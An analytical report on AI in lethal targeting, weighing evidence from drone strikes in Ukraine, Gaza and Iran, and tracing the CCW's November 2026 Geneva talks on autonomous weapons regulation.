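Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist in 2026 about a single test some two years earlier that, if his account is true, would clearly qualify as an autonomous attack. He said ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut, then switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026).

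In a Ukrainian test of fully autonomous drones, people chose only the area and time of the attack. Nobody watched the drones strike. Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area, and these found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The team inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. That may well be right, but the front near Bakhmut was full of artillery, mines and piloted drones, any of which could have killed the soldiers.

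Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only for the last step. But he had little reason to invent a test that those rules would seem to forbid. A Ukrainian commander responded that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions. His response covers only his own unit and neither confirms nor rules out a one-off test by somebody else.

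Other publications repeated the story with increasing certainty. Ars Technica qualified its account with "if true". Small Wars Journal did too, but also wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, then called the incident the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. The OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. None of these publications added a witness account, a recording or an examination of a body.

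### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts based this conclusion on several kinds of evidence. The Molniya drones they recovered carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. The contents of one unencrypted computer included images of the terrain along the route and code listing the kinds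 of objects the system should recognise and attack.

The missing antennas show that nobody was piloting the drone, but a drone can also fly a fixed route without a pilot. The code is better evidence of autonomous targeting. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to choose a target there, and its developers had trained it to look for propane tanks. So people chose the city, the site, the time and the type of object, and the drone chose only which tank to hit.

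The drone hit none of them. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close to the three people it killed. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) describes it as crashing into a wall. The three may therefore have died because the drone steered badly, whether or not its software had picked a tank by then.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, asks who intended these deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. The question matters for a criminal trial, but responsibility in the ordinary sense seems fairly clear, because anyone who sends explosives to blow up gas tanks at a petrol station in a city can foresee that people will be nearby.

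The evidence has two main weaknesses. It comes almost entirely from Ukraine, which has reason to publicise Russian attacks on civilians. And although New York Times reporters inspected the wreckage of two drones and photographed the Nvidia module inside each, Meduza points out that the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine, but denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track devices through resellers. Neither Meduza nor The Insider carried a reply from the Russian armed forces.

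Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, considered these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting, according to The Insider. Her reading of the evidence is reasonable, but nothing reported supports the broader claim that a machine decided to kill these three people.

### Whether anyone has confirmed an autonomous attack on people

By early December 2026, nobody had independently confirmed that an autonomous weapon other than a mine had selected a person as its target and attacked. The Bakhmut test most resembles such an attack, but the evidence for it is one manufacturer's account and an inference from two bodies. The physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better, but the weapon's intended target there was an object.

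This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in August. The day after the New York Times published its investigation, AsiaOne reported that armies were not known to have used fully autonomous weapons against human targets, and Guterres and Spoljaric said the world was "close to" a red line. Both statements can be true even if the report from Zaporizhzhia is accurate. The distinction makes no difference to the families of the dead, and the ICRC's restrictions on targets and places are meant for this kind of attack.

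The evidence about where the technology is heading is stronger. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently, though no deaths had been reported there. Since Fedorov described similar tests by his own country, propaganda probably does not explain all of the reports.

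Private developers are working on the same thing. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped a Russian group from using Claude to develop a fully autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The group had used Anthropic's coding tool to write and test software. This shows that the group intended to build the swarm and had some access to skilled help, but not that the swarm ever flew.

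### Target recommendations in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about how much judgement people exercised when they approved targets that software had proposed. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that a new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting in 2021. This is one of the firmer figures available because Kohavi gave it proudly and on the record.

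The most detailed criticism came from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described the Gospel, a system that recommended buildings to target, and Lavender, which rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage early in the war, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

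The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding that it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the entire list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. One officer spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could get through the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

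The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Gault writes that the army told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but that admission came from the unnamed officers, and the army rejects it.

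Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about individuals for analysts to use, but they differ over whether the analysts actually examined the results. A rule requiring an examination does not show that one took place. The agreement among six officers is substantial evidence, but the public cannot check who they are, how typical their units were, or what the 20-second figure leaves out.

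The officers' account also differs from the experiments on Israeli personnel, who were more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by software than those proposed by colleagues. Pressure may explain the difference. Abraham's sources described commanders demanding more and more targets in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, while participants in the experiments faced no such demands. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry.

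The most consequential number in Abraham's report is one that officers attributed to commanders, not software. They said commanders had decided to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army disputes that it allowed excessive harm. If the officers are right, this policy would have led to many civilian deaths even with a flawless list of militants, and greater human control over each recommendation would not have changed it.

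### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence to help staff find targets and plan strikes, which people then approve. The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war.

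A rate of 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to consider each target because several teams can work in parallel. If there had been 50 teams, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners also prepare many targets, such as air bases and missile sites, months or years before a war begins, so the opening day's strikes rely on much work done earlier.

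A better measure is the number of working hours people spent checking each target. The earlier comparison of a 20-person unit using Maven with a cell of more than 2,000 people in 2003 suggests how widely this could vary. If 2,000 people worked for 24 hours without a break, they could spend 48 working hours on each of 1,000 targets, while 20 people could spend about 29 minutes. These figures are only illustrations, because the Pentagon has not said how many people checked the Iranian targets or when.

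The headline rate alone therefore shows little about human control, but it does show how much more checking an army must do to prevent the large-scale mistakes Spoljaric warned about.

### The school in Minab

On the war's opening day, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 150 and 175 people were reported killed, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that relies on a Bloomberg investigation. Newsweek reports that about 120 children died.

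The school in Minab was struck by a Tomahawk, which flies to a target that people have assigned to it, so the missile was not an autonomous weapon. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison applies to people trusting a machine's output too readily, but not to the missile itself. The failure happened before launch, when someone put the site on a target list and others left it there.

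Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan adds that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians, and that staff had relied on the AI system for work that used to take analysts hours. Newsweek also mentions unheeded warnings. The headlines were much simpler. Erfan's attributes the strike to AI, as does that of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, although the article's text lists excessive use of Maven as only one contributing factor.

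Old data can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff located the wrong building and checked it against databases that did not show the embassy's current address. In Minab, software may have made a similar mistake more likely by presenting an old record as a ready target, or by leaving fewer people with less time to question it. Or the record may have been wrong for years and would have misled any planner. Bloomberg's sources blame a combination of these causes but do not make clear how much each mattered.

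Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if the officials are right, because users can rely too heavily on software that is working correctly but displaying an outdated record. But a company that sells software to speed up decisions has some responsibility to show users how old the information is, and it is not publicly known whether Maven did so here.

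Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His first point describes how the system is supposed to work, but not how carefully anyone checked this target. The second is probably more important, because if a model's maker cannot find out what it did in an attack, outsiders have to depend on the armed forces to tell them.

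The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public knows about the causes only from officials describing an unpublished document. Their account is more credible because it is detailed and damaging to their own institution, but they may also find it convenient to blame software for the effects of staffing decisions.

### Whether AI has made strikes more precise

This list of cases is biased, as supporters of military AI would point out, because a strike that AI helped to call off never makes the news. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), its version of the New York Times investigation, also notes that some experts argue autonomous weapons are safer than other weapons.

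The best support for them comes from final-stage guidance. Bondar estimated in a 2025 CSIS report that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need an average of one or two drones per hit, instead of five to ten. Fewer drones would explode in the wrong place, provided the army did not use the ones it saved for more attacks.

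But a weapon can hit exactly what its users aimed at and still kill the wrong people. Both missiles in Minab apparently struck the site that planners had chosen. Final-stage guidance improves the aim. For decision-support software, precision in choosing the target matters most, and the public evidence on that is much less favourable.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines the first years of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the present system. The programme introduced its image-recognition software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased. A version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), presents this finding as a rebuttal to claims that Maven made targeting more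 accurate.

The finding undercuts confident claims of precision, but the evidence cannot establish that AI caused the deaths, as readers may infer from the headline. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of declared US strikes there rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians with or without Maven. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still secret, so nobody outside the government can separate its effect from that of the looser rules.

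In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third man, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

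If Barakat is telling the truth, the software found a real vehicle faster than people could have. But it could not determine whether the men inside were a threat, and by drawing attention to them, it may have made them look like one. Better detection saves civilians only if someone then has the time and information to identify the people detected.

Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the precision of each one. If software halved the average number of civilians killed per strike but allowed an army to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

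### What investigators would need to see

Investigators of an autonomous weapon's attack would need to establish who or what selected the target. Wreckage can show that a drone had a suitable computer and no antenna, as in Zaporizhzhia, but the decisive evidence would be the weapon's log. The log would record what the camera saw, which object the software recognised and with what level of confidence, when the weapon committed to the attack, and whether any human command arrived in between. The mission file would show the area, duration and permitted kinds of target.

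Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without a link under jamming, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted. This is true if the drones keep no record or destroy it on impact. But some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and carried unencrypted data. A state could also require its weapons to carry a protected recorder like those on airliners, though it would not want the enemy to recover one.

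The Kargu-2 and Bakhmut cases would need similar evidence. In Libya, a log or a recording of the operator's screen could show whether somebody had approved a strike. Near Bakhmut, video of the field before and after the test would at least show whether the two soldiers were alive when the quadcopters arrived.

When a strike relies on decision-support software, the weapon's log would not help investigators, because the weapon worked as its users intended. They would need the original recommendation, its sources and their dates, what the reviewer saw on the screen, how long the review took and whether anyone objected. For Minab, they would want to know when someone last checked the site's entry and who could have removed it. For Gaza, a record of how many recommendations reviewers rejected would be particularly useful. If a reviewer approved nearly everything, the software might be excellent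 or the reviewer might not be checking its recommendations at all, so investigators would also have to re-examine a random sample of the approved targets.

Testing the claim about precision would require comparing strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement, with an independent count of the civilian dead. Armed forces hold most of these records and classify them. So far no army has published such a comparison, although one that believes its software saves lives could do so without naming targets.

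## The Geneva talks and what they decided in November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have argued about limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 without having such records. Their talks are the best guide to how far states will bind themselves. In November 2026 the parties agreed to draft an international text by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

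### From discussion to a draft text

In 2013 the parties wanted experts only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records.

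In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon, which helps explain why governments with opposite policies could all accept them.

Supporters of a treaty failed to get a negotiating mandate at the next review conference, in December 2021. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, complained that delegates had worked out a compromise behind closed doors that ignored what the vast majority of participating countries wanted. The parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and the word "elaborate" was used again five years later.

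In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument, according to the United Nations (2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments that disagreed about the goal could still work on the same text. For the first time the group had three years, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The group needed all three years and met formally for ten days in each.

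The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the work around a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as positions changed. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of December 18, 2025, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the ICRC's definition. The experts also agreed that no part of the text would have consensus until the whole text did. This made early concessions safer, but it also let any government reopen the text in the final week.

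The rest of the CCW was barely functioning. Its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported, and delegates skipped the general debate. But support for negotiations was growing. During the group's session in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will.

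### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind the CCW, but no member can veto them. The First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, voted 164 to 5 in favour in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. On October 29, 2026, it voted 163 to 5 in favour, with nine abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

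Support stayed about the same while the requests became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while the 2026 resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". A government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could still vote for the 2026 resolution, so the 163 votes are strong evidence of support for negotiations but much weaker evidence of support for a treaty.

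The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, then against those of 2025 and 2026. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2026 resolution. India voted against the first resolution in 2023 but did not vote against the 2026 one.

### The expert report of September 2026

The experts held their final session from August 31 to September 4, 2026. In den Bosch reminded them that their task was to agree on a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The experts adopted a report by consensus on the last day.

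He presented it the following week to the committee preparing the review conference. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is also the fullest public source on what most governments wanted. In den Bosch said the experts had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, on the need for control and human judgement to ensure that the law is followed, and on measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. They had also agreed that it must be possible to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, a requirement similar to the ICRC's test for unpredictable weapons.

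Many practical details were missing. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France noted the absence of legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical requirements for testing. Without such details, a general requirement of human control doesn't settle questions such as how long a weapon may search near a town.

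Austria said a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, attributes the weakening of the text to the United States and Russia, and quotes a participant who called it "death by a thousand paper cuts". The US delegation said the group had lacked the time to agree on some topics. Both accounts may be partly right, since reopening agreed paragraphs in the final week leaves less time for other topics.

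### What governments wanted

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully covered autonomous weapons and that there was no convincing reason for new restrictions. It said the weapons had large advantages and could reduce harm. It also said that human control was important and that each state should choose its own form of control. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion. According to the legal news site Jurist, it had previously argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

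Russia's position would let it continue its current practice almost unchanged. If each government decides what control means, it can call nearly any procedure human control, including a single decision at launch. Russia has an obvious reason to want that freedom, given its reported tests around Zaporizhzhia.

The United States made the more technical argument that developing an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work. It praised the experts' description of autonomous weapons and their paragraphs on human judgement. It suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and specialised subgroups, and wanted governments to voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. Jurist reports that at the November conference the US favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Its request for more time was reasonable, given how much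 the report had left out, but a long expert discussion also benefits a government that opposes a treaty.

Israel voted against the General Assembly resolution in October. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty. In earlier rounds, Israel had argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomy could bring military and humanitarian benefits.

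China's delegation supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether those rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban in principle while giving up very little.

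India wanted the group to have enough time to keep deliberating. It warned against impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology, and said states face different security situations. It also wanted governments to discuss how they were applying the agreed elements at home, and opposed parallel sets of rules in other forums.

Ukraine has conflicting interests because Russia attacks it with drones and it is also testing its own autonomous systems. A treaty that Ukraine joined and Russia did not would restrict only Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers to spare than Russia.

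European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the strongest supporters of a treaty. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and political commitments. France said the new mandate could be to negotiate a future instrument, but was willing to work on other wording. Britain asked only for a mandate that built on the September report and had broad support, and Italy asked only for an agreed approach.

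BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany and the United States as countries that resisted binding obligations. This is consistent with France's September statement, because a government can agree to negotiate an instrument without agreeing that it should be a treaty.

The pro-treaty states argued that general rules were not enough. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. This is essentially the ICRC's fear about loose interpretations. Austria also said that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. Panama suggested limiting the discussions to five days if the parties only wanted to repeat the old ones.

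### Two proposals for a protocol

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a complete draft in time for that year's annual meeting. They left the specific prohibitions and restrictions to the negotiators, who would start from the elements agreed in September.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the conference committee on new weapons, published his own proposal on October 23. It provided for 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The two plans differed by only five days of talks, but the seven states wanted a result a year earlier. His later deadline gave reluctant governments more time to consult their armed forces, but also gave opponents another year to delay.

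Both plans would have committed the parties to producing a binding protocol. Belgium warned that failing to adopt such a mandate would considerably weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with current threats.

### The dispute over the European Union

Four days before the conference, a dispute largely unrelated to autonomous weapons arose in the talks. The EU has taken part in CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On November 12 and 13, Russia refused to let two smaller CCW meetings begin their formal work unless the parties restricted when observers could speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Both meetings ended without an agenda.

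Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single period at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state said an observer had broken this condition, the whole period would end. Ireland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would gain powers that belonged to the meeting's president. The United States also objected to the proposal.

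The main conference opened on Monday, November 16, and Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. In his view, this deprived them of their mandate to review the convention.

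Rauf also criticised the EU, saying that many delegations increasingly saw it as disruptive and hypocritical because it spoke forcefully about Ukraine but said relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. Some delegations may therefore have sympathised with Russia's complaint. But Russia's proposal would have restricted every observer, including civil society organisations that had never mentioned Ukraine.

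The informal format also makes it harder to establish who weakened the text. The decisive sessions were closed to the public, and the most detailed public account is by Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a legal advocacy group critical of the outcome. He gives exact wording and approximate times, but attributes his account of Russia's objections and its delegation's instructions to participants.

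### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The text then changed repeatedly until the early hours of Saturday.

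| When | Wording under discussion | What treaty supporters lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Agreement that the talks should produce a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | The assumption that new rules were necessary |
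| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A guarantee that the result would be a protocol |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A protocol as the default result |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise of binding elements |
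| 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | A commitment to negotiate, and to any particular content |

The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the CCW is already a framework for separate protocols. The protocol's stated purpose was more important. It would codify law, which means writing down what already applies, and add further rules only "where appropriate". A protocol limited to codifying would have conceded much of the argument to the states that consider existing IHL sufficient.

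The word "presumption" would have made the text a protocol by default if governments could not agree on its legal form. Without the word, supporters of a treaty had to win the argument for a protocol again at the end.

Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 version because it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. An outsider cannot tell whether that was true or a bargaining position.

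The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The word "instrument" does not rule one out either. In 2002 the CCW parties told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later the parties adopted a binding protocol. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention and the 2002 mandate specified negotiations, while the 2026 mandate specifies neither.

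The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious. Those words would have required even a voluntary instrument to identify some weapons or uses as unacceptable. The experts could now fulfil their mandate by agreeing on a list of good practices for testing and training.

The phrase "by consensus" cost supporters less, since the mandates of 2021 and 2023 had also contained it.

The conference ended just before 5:00 on Saturday, November 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Some accounts give November 20 because that was the last scheduled day. The draft final document delegates approved fits Løvold's account. According to Jurist, the parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and postponed the choice between a binding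 protocol and a non-binding framework.

Reports differ on who was mainly responsible for the failure. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia, while Løvold and Jurist also blame the United States. The objections reported from the final hours came from Russia, though the US had worked against binding rules earlier. Russia refused, so the US never had to decide whether to block a protocol alone, and nobody outside its delegation can know whether it would have done so.

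### How many states support a treaty

News reports gave very different numbers of supporters, mostly because they counted different things.

| Number | Who was counted | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 | States at the November conference | A one-year deadline for a protocol |
| Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | States that had declared a position by August 2026 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
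| 98 | States counted halfway through the conference | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it |
| 130 | States worldwide | A new treaty |
| 163 | UN members voting in October 2026 | Negotiations on an "instrument" |

The August figure and the figure of 98 both come from Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign published the second under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument. Being open to one is a weaker commitment than the headline implies, and some of the 98 might have refused particular prohibitions once negotiations began.

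"Around 100" is presumably this number rounded. The Guardian's "more than 100", which Bot Mutiny repeats, may come from a broader list of states that had called for a new law at some point. The 130 that Løvold cites is a worldwide count that includes some countries outside the CCW.

The most relevant figure for the November decision is probably the 98 states in support. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about 77% of the treaty's 128 parties. Some of the other 30 had probably not stated a position. Under the consensus rule, however, even 127 supporters could not have overridden one objection.

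### Whether the outcome was a step forward

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Swiss government said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

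The earlier mandates partly support this view. In 2013 the experts could only discuss questions. In 2021 they could work out "possible measures", in 2023 the elements of an instrument, and now they can draft the instrument itself. They also have to recommend whether it should be binding, so governments cannot avoid that question indefinitely. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, so the conference could easily have ended with no decision on autonomous weapons.

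Critics judged the result against what the majority had wanted. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result raised doubts about whether the whole negotiating framework was viable. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the parties were postponing the problem for another two years. The ICRC also regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

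At the preparatory meeting in September, Switzerland's delegation said that negotiations were the "logical next step" and that simply renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. The new mandate does more than renew the old one, but it falls short of starting negotiations. A country presiding over a conference also has a reason to defend the outcome.

The critics seem closer to the truth about the central issue. The drafting task is more definite than before, but no government has accepted any new limit on its weapons or promised to accept one later. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had co-sponsored the faster proposal, told the Associated Press that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The October vote and the November failure suggest that most governments were ready to move faster but that a few of the most important military powers were not.

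### What the new mandate allows

In 2027 and 2028 the experts may draft a complete text, with binding rules, voluntary measures or both. The mandate allows them to include the ICRC's two prohibitions but doesn't require them to discuss any prohibition. The conference left it to the group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

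A government that opposes a treaty will have several chances to stop it. It can object to a paragraph while the experts are drafting, refuse to recommend a binding protocol, or block adoption at a later CCW meeting, even after cooperating for two years.

The experts' description of autonomous weapons would normally exclude decision-support software, so the talks are also unlikely to settle the problems reported from Gaza and Iran.

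Even a complete success would take time to have legal effect. A CCW protocol comes into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. The most recent one, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in 2003 and came into force three years later. If governments adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and accepted it at the same pace, it would come into force in late 2031 and bind only the states that had joined. By then, armies would have had five years since the Geneva conference to buy the weapons and train with them.

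### Talks outside the consensus rule

Some supporters of a treaty want to stop depending on Russia's consent. Panama suggested exploring one option, Article 8 of the CCW, which allows any party to propose an additional protocol and requires the UN to convene a conference if a majority of the parties agree. A majority of the 128 parties is 65. By August, Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties as ready to negotiate, which would be just enough if all of them also supported this procedure.

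Article 8 would bring states to a conference, but the conference might not produce a treaty. The article lets participating states agree on a new protocol, and Russia would certainly argue that this still requires consensus. Supporters could answer that the convention never uses the word "consensus", much as IFSH argues about the rules of procedure.

The General Assembly could also vote to start negotiations. A large majority, 163 states, backed its October resolution asking the CCW to hold talks, but some of them might oppose a competing process in New York.

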